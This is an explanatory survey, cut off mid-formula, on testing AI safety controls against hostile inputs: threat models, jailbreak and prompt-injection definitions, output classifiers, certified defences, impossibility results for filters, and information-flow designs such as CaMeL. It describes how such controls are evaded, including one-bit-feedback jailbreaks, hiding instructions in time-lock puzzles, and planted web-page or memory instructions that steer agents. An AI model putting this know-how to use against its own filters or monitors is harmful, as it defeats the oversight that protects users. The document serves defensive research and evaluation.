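# Testing whether an AI safety control withstands hostile inputs, and how the attacker's access should set the test

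## What it means for a control to withstand hostile inputs

A safety control is a measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from producing a specified harmful outcome. Some controls are part of the model, as when developers train a language model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as filters on what users send and what the model answers, or limits on what a software agent may do without a person's approval. Because some people want the harmful outcome, developers and outside researchers attack these controls to find the weaknesses first. The people or programs they use for this are called a red team.

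Testing controls with hostile inputs grew out of work on fooling classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. According to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Designers of modern ciphers can often prove a cipher secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that nobody has a comparable proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers adopt many protections because they appear to work. How strong that evidence is depends on who has attacked the protection so far, what access they had, and how hard they tried.

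### A chat assistant and its output classifier

Suppose a company offers the public a chat assistant that must not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The company has trained the assistant to refuse such requests and has added an output classifier. This second, smaller model reads each draft answer before the user sees it, scores how likely the draft is to contain the forbidden help, and withholds the answer if the score passes a threshold. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks and defences for language models, calls such a control a "post-filter". The other places it lists for a control are a filter on the input, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the model's training, and the process by which the model picks its next words.

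An allowed input is any input that the attacker can submit through the interface open to them, even if the terms of service forbid it. For a user of this assistant, that means any sequence of messages up to the length limit, in any language or none, along with any files the interface accepts.

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do what its developer forbids. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt, T(P). A human or automated judge then counts the attack as a success only if the model's answer to T(P) fulfils the original request, P. The judge uses P because T(P) may look nothing like it. The attack fails if the model responds to T(P) with harmless content, even though it hasn't refused. A universal jailbreak works across nearly all requests in a forbidden domain,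 so the attacker doesn't need to devise a new one for each request.

Prompt injection involves a different culprit. Say the assistant can browse, and a user asks it to summarise a web page on which the page's author has planted instructions to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line by whose intent the attacker works against: the developer's in a jailbreak, the user's in a prompt injection. The weakness behind it, in NIST's account, is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. (NIST also applies "prompt injection" to users who override the developer's instructions, and calls the web-page case "indirect". The narrower sense, third parties only, is more useful for testing, since it keeps the attacker and the user apart.)

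The older term, adversarial example, comes from image classification and means an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it using a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small limit ε. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies it. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a usual limit is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which a person will hardly notice. All the images within that limit make up the norm ball around x. A colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so its norm ball can contain roughly 10^3780 images. Robust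 accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack used, within the stated norm ball.

Restricting the attacker to a small ball around the original input makes errors easy to identify. A change that small does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so if the model's answer changes, the model is wrong and no human has to judge. This shortcut is not available for the chat assistant, because its attacker has no original to stay close to and may send a message unlike any that came before. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the altered program need not resemble the original as long as it still does its damage. They acknowledge that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness against more realistic attackers, but they hold that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it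 too.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that achieve the harmful outcome, and a writer has to say which. Suppose a red team pursues 100 goals with 50 attempts at each, and 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 25 of the goals. The success rate is 0.8% by attempt and 25% by goal, and a reader who sees only one of these figures may be badly misled. Xu and colleagues add that the rate alone doesn't show whether an attack works again when repeated.

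The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the control wrongly blocks. It should be reported with the share of attacks that succeed, because a classifier that withholds every answer defeats every jailbreak. If the assistant receives a million harmless questions a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means the control blocks a thousand of them. The company can tighten the threshold to catch more attacks, but the control will then block more harmless questions too. For controls that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how the two rates change with the threshold instead of reporting a single point. They also note that where attacks are rare and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary performance may be unacceptable.

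### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. If a company says only that "our classifier is robust", it can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, so no experiment counts against the claim. Or a critic can refute the claim without running a test, by pointing out that somebody with access to the server could flip bits in the classifier's memory.

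The attacker's goal determines which errors matter. Someone who tricks the classifier into blocking a soup recipe has caused an error but is no closer to making a chemical weapon. Malware defenders likewise worry much more about malicious programs that pass as benign than about benign programs flagged as malicious.

An attacker's access is what they can send to the model and what they get back. Levels of access can be ranked by how much they reveal.

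| Access | What comes back to the attacker | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The model's internal numbers, and the exact effect of any small change to the input | Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model |
| Scores | The output together with numerical probabilities | A customer of a programming interface (API) that returns them |
| Outputs only | The text or the label, without numbers | A chat user; an API customer where the provider hides the scores |
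| "Blocked" or "not blocked" | One yes-or-no signal per input | A chat user, as regards a separate classifier |
| No queries to the target | Nothing | The author of a web page that an agent reads |

The top row is white-box access, where the attacker sees the model's parameters (also called weights) and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to move the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, with or without scores. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses the first three rows as its test settings. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) has a "no-box" class for the last row.

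An attacker can have different levels of access to different components. In the running example, the chat user sees the assistant's full text when an answer comes through, but gets only a single bit from the classifier. The term "black-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which component it describes.

An output classifier does not constrain someone who holds a model's open weights, because they run the model on their own machine and can leave the classifier out. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, a power NIST lists separately as "model control". Any claim about what such a model will not do has to rest on the model itself. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on the institute's tests, that open-weight models were roughly 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

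The web-page author is at the bottom for a different reason. The author can alter a document that the model will read, which NIST calls "resource control", but cannot query the model. Such an attacker may develop the text on another model and hope it also works on the target, as attacks on one image classifier often work on others. If anyone can buy an account with the same agent, though, the author can practise on it, and a higher row is the right one for the test.

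Attackers with limited access may still learn what was withheld from them. Those who see only labels can still fool image classifiers, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers used repeated queries to approximate a hidden model from its labels alone, and others in which they recovered scores that a language-model provider had meant to withhold. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an automated attack that evaded the strongest classifiers in commercial use with only a single bit of feedback per query. Hiding scores makes an attacker use more queries, but whether it gives any further protection has to be measured.

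A control that truly withstands an attacker with more access, such as access to the model's weights, also withstands one with less, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the reverse does not follow. Whether testers should therefore have more access than the expected attacker is a practical question, and experiments that vary access and feedback bear on it.

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send before running out of money, time or accounts. The budget should also include computing power, since an attacker may develop most of the attack on their own hardware before sending anything.

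### What the attacker knows, and Kerckhoffs's principle

Knowing how a control works is different from having access to the model, although the usual terms conflate them. NIST, for example, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A former employee may know how the company trained its classifier, what its written policy forbids and roughly where the threshold lies, but have only an ordinary chat account. A hobbyist may have all the weights of an open model without knowing what its developer trained it on. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what attackers know from what they can alter or observe, and notes that research often treats each item as simply present or absent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a more detailed list.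 It covers whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and any random choices made in use, then whether the attacker can send queries and what kind of output they receive.

Testers usually decide how much of this to assume the attacker knows by following a principle from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for any cipher system an army might adopt. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs explained that by secrecy he meant that of the material part of the system, the tables, code books and machines, rather than that of the key. An army must give this material to many people and may lose a copy in any engagement, so the enemy could obtain it even if no clerk commits treason.

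*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designers should therefore assume that attackers know the design, but they don't have to publish it.

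Carlini and colleagues argue that the assumption also applies to machine learning, even under black-box threat models, where the attacker may lack the weights but should still know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires slightly less, that the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. Under either standard, the company must assume its users know that an output classifier exists, what kind of model it is and how the company trained it.

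An output classifier has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key, so the company has to say what it expects to keep secret and why it can. Carlini and colleagues give two tests for a legitimate secret: the defender can replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input pass both tests. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what the output should have been can find it by subtraction. The classifier's weights also make a poor key, because the company has to retrain the classifier to replace them, and an attacker may be able to build a working approximation through repeated queries. The threshold is easy to change, but an attacker can find it again by probing.

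### A claim about every allowed input

Ordinary accuracy is an average, which a tester can estimate from a sample. Robustness means that no allowed input produces the harmful outcome. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. One successful attack is enough to disprove robustness, but even many failed attacks don't prove it, because an input that nobody tried may still work.

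They illustrate the gap with a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately and may find it in an afternoon. In principle, testers could compute the worst case exactly by finding the most damaging input within the permitted set. That search is almost always too large, as the size of the norm ball suggests, so they run the best attacks they have. The result is an upper bound on the control's robustness, and it tells a reader little unless the testers used adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular control. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that a model's answer cannot change anywhere in a stated set of inputs, and it holds only for that set.

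Since nobody can check every message a person might type, a usable claim has to be narrower than "robust" and say where it stops:

> Control C prevents outcome H against an attacker with goal G, knowledge K, access A and budget B, with a failure rate of at most p and a false-positive rate of at most f.

For the running example, with numbers invented for the purpose, it might read:

> The output classifier, with its currently deployed version and threshold (C), prevents the assistant from delivering usable help with making a chemical weapon, as judged by two specialists against a written standard (H). The attacker wants a full answer to at least one of ten specified questions (G), knows the classifier's design and training method but not its weights (K), has ordinary chat accounts that show either an answer or a block notice (A), and can send 10,000 messages over 30 days (B). This attacker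 has at most a 1% chance of success (p), and the classifier withholds at most 0.1% of harmless answers (f).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and it is seldom honest to claim that a control never fails. The failure rate p is the chance that an attacker who spends the whole budget succeeds at least once, not the chance that a single message succeeds. If each message independently had one chance in a thousand of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in a thousand messages would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping p at 1% over 10,000 messages requires a rate per message near one in a million, and real attackers succeed more often than this formula predicts because they learn from each reply. The bound also has to hold for every strategy available to the attacker, not just the average one.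 If p is above zero, one lucky success does not refute the claim, but a method that works whenever someone repeats it does.

An attack from outside the stated limits does not refute the claim. If a researcher beats the classifier using scores that chat users never see, Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research and not a break, since the defender never claimed to resist it. The attack may still show that the company defined A too narrowly, for instance because it sells the same assistant through an API that returns scores.

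Researchers disagree most about B. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it holds out. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likewise holds that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. But a company that runs its own service can count messages and close accounts, and a limit it actually enforces is part of the protection.

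Kerckhoffs faced a version of this dispute. Some authorities of his day held that battlefield orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that many messages matter for longer than a day, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A universal jailbreak is similar, because once one person has found it, others can copy it with almost no effort. So for a control on a task as dangerous as this one, B has to be the budget of the most determined person who might find a way through and share it, even if the typical user would give up after ten messages.

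## What mathematical proofs can guarantee

A certificate guarantees that a control works on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the control and however many queries they can pay for, so the threat model doesn't need to limit the attacker's knowledge, access or budget. The certificate's value depends on how many of the attacker's allowed inputs are in the set.

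### How randomized smoothing produces a certificate

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is hard. As of 2019, the methods that gave exact answers had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 internal units. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by proving a property of a vote among a classifier's answers. Their technique works with any classifier, however large, because the proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals.

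Suppose a classifier has to label a photograph in which each pixel value runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The defender makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of every copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. This whole voting system is called the smoothed classifier.

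An attacker who alters the photograph a little also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one, so a lopsided vote cannot turn round at once. How far the attacker must go depends on the winning label's share of the vote, p_A, and the runner-up's share, p_B:

> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. R is a distance in the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

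With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two bell-curve points are 2.326 and −2.326. They are 4.653 apart, and multiplying that distance by σ/2 = 0.25 gives R ≈ 1.16.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. With two labels, this classifier splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction of travel. Every 0.5 the attacker moves brings the image one standard deviation closer to that boundary. The winning label's share falls from 99% to about 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0 and to 50% at 1.16, where it loses its majority. Any other classifier with the same vote keeps at least as large a share for the winning label. They also prove that the vote shares alone can't give a larger guarantee, because beyond R there is always some classifier that fits the vote and changes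 its answer.

The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling. For their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely winner. They then used another 100,000 to set a cautious lower limit on its share of the vote, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate can be made with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker whose changes stay within the certified radius cannot change the answer, but can make the vote close enough that the system abstains. Anyone using the method in a safety control has to decide what happens when it abstains, since letting the input through would give attackers a way past the control.

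Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet it was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but obscures the images, so accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 67% for the model that did best at 0.5 to 44% for the one that did best at 3.0. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, but an image without one is not necessarily vulnerable.

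### What the norm ball leaves out

The certificate establishes that the model gives the same answer everywhere in the ball around a given input. To conclude that no allowed input produces the harmful outcome, a defender needs two more premises, either of which can fail. Every input an attacker would send must lie within the certified distance of some input the model handles correctly, and the correct answer must be the same throughout the ball.

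A small sticker can change an image by more than the distance a certificate covers. Suppose a sticker of 10 by 10 pixels covers 0.2% of a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and turns that area from black (0) to white (1). The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so changing 100 pixels by 1 each gives a distance of 10, more than eight times the certified radius of 1.16. Turning just two pixels from black to white gives a distance of 1.41, which is already outside the radius. An attacker who changed all 100 pixels equally and stayed within the radius could change each by only 0.116, or about 30 of the 255 steps in a digital image. The certificate therefore offers no protection against the black-to-white sticker, although this doesn't show that the sticker would fool the classifier.

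Some changes that people hardly notice also count as large under the usual norms. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but for most pictures is a large change under any of these norms. Rotations cause the same problem. If the attacker takes a new photograph, there is no original to measure it against.

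Even for small changes, a certificate in one norm may not cover an attacker whose limit is in another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes this mismatch in a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, where the certificate uses the L2 norm but the threat model limits the change to each feature separately. The L2 radius needed to cover a per-value limit is that limit multiplied by the square root of the number of values. With the usual image limit of 8/255, a colour thumbnail of 3,072 values needs an L2 radius of 1.74, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 12.2. The certificate of 1.16 falls short of both. Researchers have adapted smoothing to certify regions of other shapes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes, but the defender still has to choose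 the shape in advance, and an attacker can make changes that fall outside it.

A certificate can also cover a wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. Smoothing certifies this useless classifier everywhere. Similarly, if an attacker submits an image that already fools the model, and noisy copies of it mostly get the same wrong label, the procedure certifies the error. Academic tests avoid this problem because the testers know every image's true label. In deployment the true label is unknown, so the certificate can't show whether somebody has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where errors may lie, and they recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. They suspect that today's certificates offer "more security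 theater than actual security". That is too harsh a judgement of the mathematics, but the phrase "certified defence" invites people to infer more than anybody has proved.

### When the answer should have changed

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance errors, in which an attacker changes what a picture shows but the model keeps giving the old answer. Researchers usually worry about the opposite error, in which the model's answer changes although the correct answer has not.

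The researchers used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained models to be robust to large changes in the input. In the main test, each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white. An algorithm altered 100 digits towards the nearest example of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit, as happened with 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

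The researchers then tested these images on a model that another team had certified. That team had proved that the model would label at least 87% of the standard test images correctly under any change of this size. On the 100 automatic images, the model kept to the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof, but it agreed with the human raters on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images where the change had made that label wrong.

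A smaller ball does not remove the difficulty. If the ball's radius is larger than ε*, the distance from an image to the nearest image with a truly different label, the model has to be wrong about some of the images inside the ball. If the radius is smaller, harmless changes that fall outside the ball, such as a shift of the picture, may still fool the model. Avoiding both problems would require a measure of distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

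A limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255, and changes of 8/255 rarely turn the object in an ordinary photograph into something else. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change only twice that size, 16/255, made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print. They also found that even digit models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more prone to invariance errors than a model with no defence. Training the models on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

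### Do real attackers stay close to an original?

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defending classifiers and found that nearly all used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within a norm ball. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to follow those rules, and ranked the cases they found by how much each restricts the attacker.

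| What the attacker's input must satisfy | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from a given original | None found |
| It keeps the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright detector and still be watchable |
| It would not look suspicious to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a camera and the guards |
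| It carries some required content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Nothing | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Someone trying to jailbreak a chat assistant belongs in the row with spam.

Part of the argument is that attackers can use easier methods. Papers on defences often describe an attacker making tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. That attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Since signs also blow down in storms, the car's designers already have to cope with a missing one.

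An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. In an extreme case, the smoothed ImageNet classifier that did best at radius 3.0 failed to label 56% of unaltered photographs correctly.

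They also ran a small experiment on the strongest defended model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken with perturbations inside its own ball. When they altered only the background and left the digit clearly visible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a single random line across the image, without access to the model's weights, they typically needed six tries to find an error.

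One reply from defenders of the norm ball is that it was always meant as a test bed. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, had helped to introduce it in earlier work as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the solutions mostly haven't carried over, because the best defences optimise the score directly and give little protection against other kinds of change.

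Carlini and colleagues favour the other reply, which is to treat the ball as a minimum requirement. In a dissent printed in the critique, Goodfellow adds that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether attackers can easily find the errors, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Small changes were a serious weakness by that standard, because a simple method reliably produced errors. He would decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

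Despite the criticism, the ball is still a reasonable minimum requirement, provided it is small enough that the true answer stays the same throughout. A control is poor if it reverses its decision over a change nobody can see. But passing such a test is little evidence that the control will withstand the attackers in the lower rows of the table, and the loss of accuracy a developer accepts to pass it may help those attackers.

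### Certificates for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no halfway point between two tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the bell-curve noise of randomized smoothing is therefore not well defined for tokens. One can count edits instead, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence with one edit, while a paraphrase may replace every word and keep the same request.

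Attackers also have less reason to keep changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, observe that a user who wants a forbidden answer has no one to hide the changes from. Automated attacks of the time got models to comply by adding strings of gibberish that any human reader would notice.

Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the detection of harmful requests rather than closeness. In their threat model, the attacker takes a harmful request P and appends up to d tokens of any kind. The defender has a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The erase-and-check procedure runs this filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the message as harmful.

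If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so whenever the filter recognises P, the procedure must flag the altered message too. This proof holds whatever the added tokens are, however the attacker found them, and whether or not the attacker has the filter's weights. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the general rule that when the attacker's move is not symmetrical, the certificate has to search in the opposite direction, which for inserted tokens means deleting them.

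Kumar and colleagues could measure the certified detection rate without running any attack, by counting how often the filter recognised harmful requests in their original form. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 requests, and a smaller classifier they had trained for the purpose caught all of 120. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of harmless messages and the smaller classifier passed 98%.

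The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. Covering 20 tokens at the end of a message takes 21 runs. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure must try every combination of deletions, which is about 18 million for a message of 50 tokens with up to six insertions. In tests with the smaller classifier, the average time per message rose from 0.01 seconds with no deletions to 4.59 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. More runs also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless message, and the Llama 2 version lost accuracy on harmless messages faster when insertions could fall in the middle.

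The guarantee does not cover jailbreaks that reword the request. If the attacker paraphrases or translates P, deleting tokens never recovers P, and the filter may not recognise the new wording. The guarantee also does not cover the 8% of plain requests that the Llama 2 filter missed. The proof establishes that padding cannot make this filter any worse, but ordinary testing is still needed to measure how good the filter is.

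Other schemes adapt the voting used in randomized smoothing to text. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a message and combines the model's responses. Its certificate holds only if an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two families of attack and found that success rates fell gradually as more characters were altered and did not drop to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with at least some stated probability, estimated from data. This is more believable, but the guarantee now depends on future attacks behaving like those measured, and an attacker who knows about the defence will look for one that behaves differently.

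Papers from 2026 make bolder claims. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* offers a guarantee on the probability that its defence succeeds, and *C-SafeGen* sets theoretical bounds on the risk in the text a model generates. A buyer should find out whether the probability in any such guarantee holds for the worst message an attacker could choose or only on average over some collection of messages.

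### Why no filter can come with a general guarantee

Erase-and-check is only as good as its filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, no general method can build a filter that provably recognises every harmful request. In the paper's setting, the model is untrusted, and the filter's designer can query it but cannot look inside. The filter must run much faster than the model and let ordinary messages through.

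The central proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can only be solved by a long calculation whose steps must be done one after another. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary message. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

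Two variants drop the requirement that the filter be faster than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key that the filter also has. Both variants defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time (the technical definition of a practical amount of time), under the more modest assumptions that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. However, the scenario is stranger because the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

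The result on output filters has different conditions. Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to judge from the text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering away certain kinds of client. They say that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to judge. A filter is much better suited to catching a plain recipe for a chemical weapon, which a specialist can recognise by reading it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output result in a more general cryptographic framework.

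Nobody deploys a language model that solves time-lock puzzles and obeys the instructions inside them, and Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. They conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe, and that whoever judges a system's inputs and outputs needs access to its internals.

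The theorems show only that no recipe yields a reliable filter for every model. They leave open whether a particular filter works well on a particular model. A company that trained its own assistant can also examine the internals, so the proof does not cover its situation. The results are more troubling for someone who buys access to another company's model and puts a filter in front of it. Because the buyer cannot examine the internals, they cannot prove that the model isn't one for which filtering fails, and must rely on tests.

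### Guarantees from the design of the system

A developer can avoid having to recognise harmful text by limiting what the text can cause, an approach that suits prompt injection. Training a model to tell data from instructions, or adding a detector for planted instructions, makes an attack less likely to succeed, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) classes all such defences as heuristic. It contrasts them with designs that track where each piece of information came from and never let untrusted data influence the planner, the component that decides what the agent does next.

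*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system in this family. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. CaMeL's planner receives only that request and writes a program that fetches the page, summarises it and sends the result to the colleague's address. Another model reads the page, but it cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the page's text, and anything derived from it, as untrusted. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules, one of which might be that an email address must never come from an untrusted source.

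If the page contains a planted instruction to forward the user's private mail, the model that reads it has no means of carrying it out. The plan contains no step that opens the mailbox, and nothing on the page can add one. This holds for any text on the page, so the defender doesn't need a norm ball or a list of known attacks. The impossibility results for filters don't apply, because the design never has to sort harmful text from harmless text.

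The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where labelled data may go, but not whether the summary is true. The page's author can still get a false statement into the summary, and the colleague who receives it may act on it. The design treats the user's own request as trusted, so it does nothing to stop a user who wants help with a weapon. The guarantee also assumes that the rules cover the harms that matter, that the enforcing software has no bugs, and that every label is right. In some systems of this kind, a language model decides how labels spread from one piece of data to the next, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's labelling.

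The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user who says "do whatever my landlord's email asks" wants the email to determine the agent's next steps, which the design forbids. The agent then has to refuse or ask the user to approve each step. A developer who claims such a guarantee should therefore report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the protection.

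An agent that keeps notes between tasks may save an instruction planted in a web page on Monday, then read the saved file on Friday as if it were its own work. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to this case. Its planner completes the whole plan before any tool runs, and saved material keeps its labels from one request to the next, so text that was untrusted on Monday is still labelled untrusted on Friday. *SPA* also introduces AgentDojo-MQ, a set of test tasks that span several requests. On these tasks, the researchers found both delayed attacks of this kind and a trade-off between strict enforcement and usefulness.

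## Attack experiments on image classifiers

Nobody has a useful proof of robustness for most neural networks, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks fail. Image classifiers have the longest record of such experiments, much of it from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Many defences looked strong in their inventors' own tests, usually because the attacks were too weak, and failed as soon as somebody else attacked them.

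### Projected gradient descent

A classifier's loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives its rule for a limit on each pixel value:

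> x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

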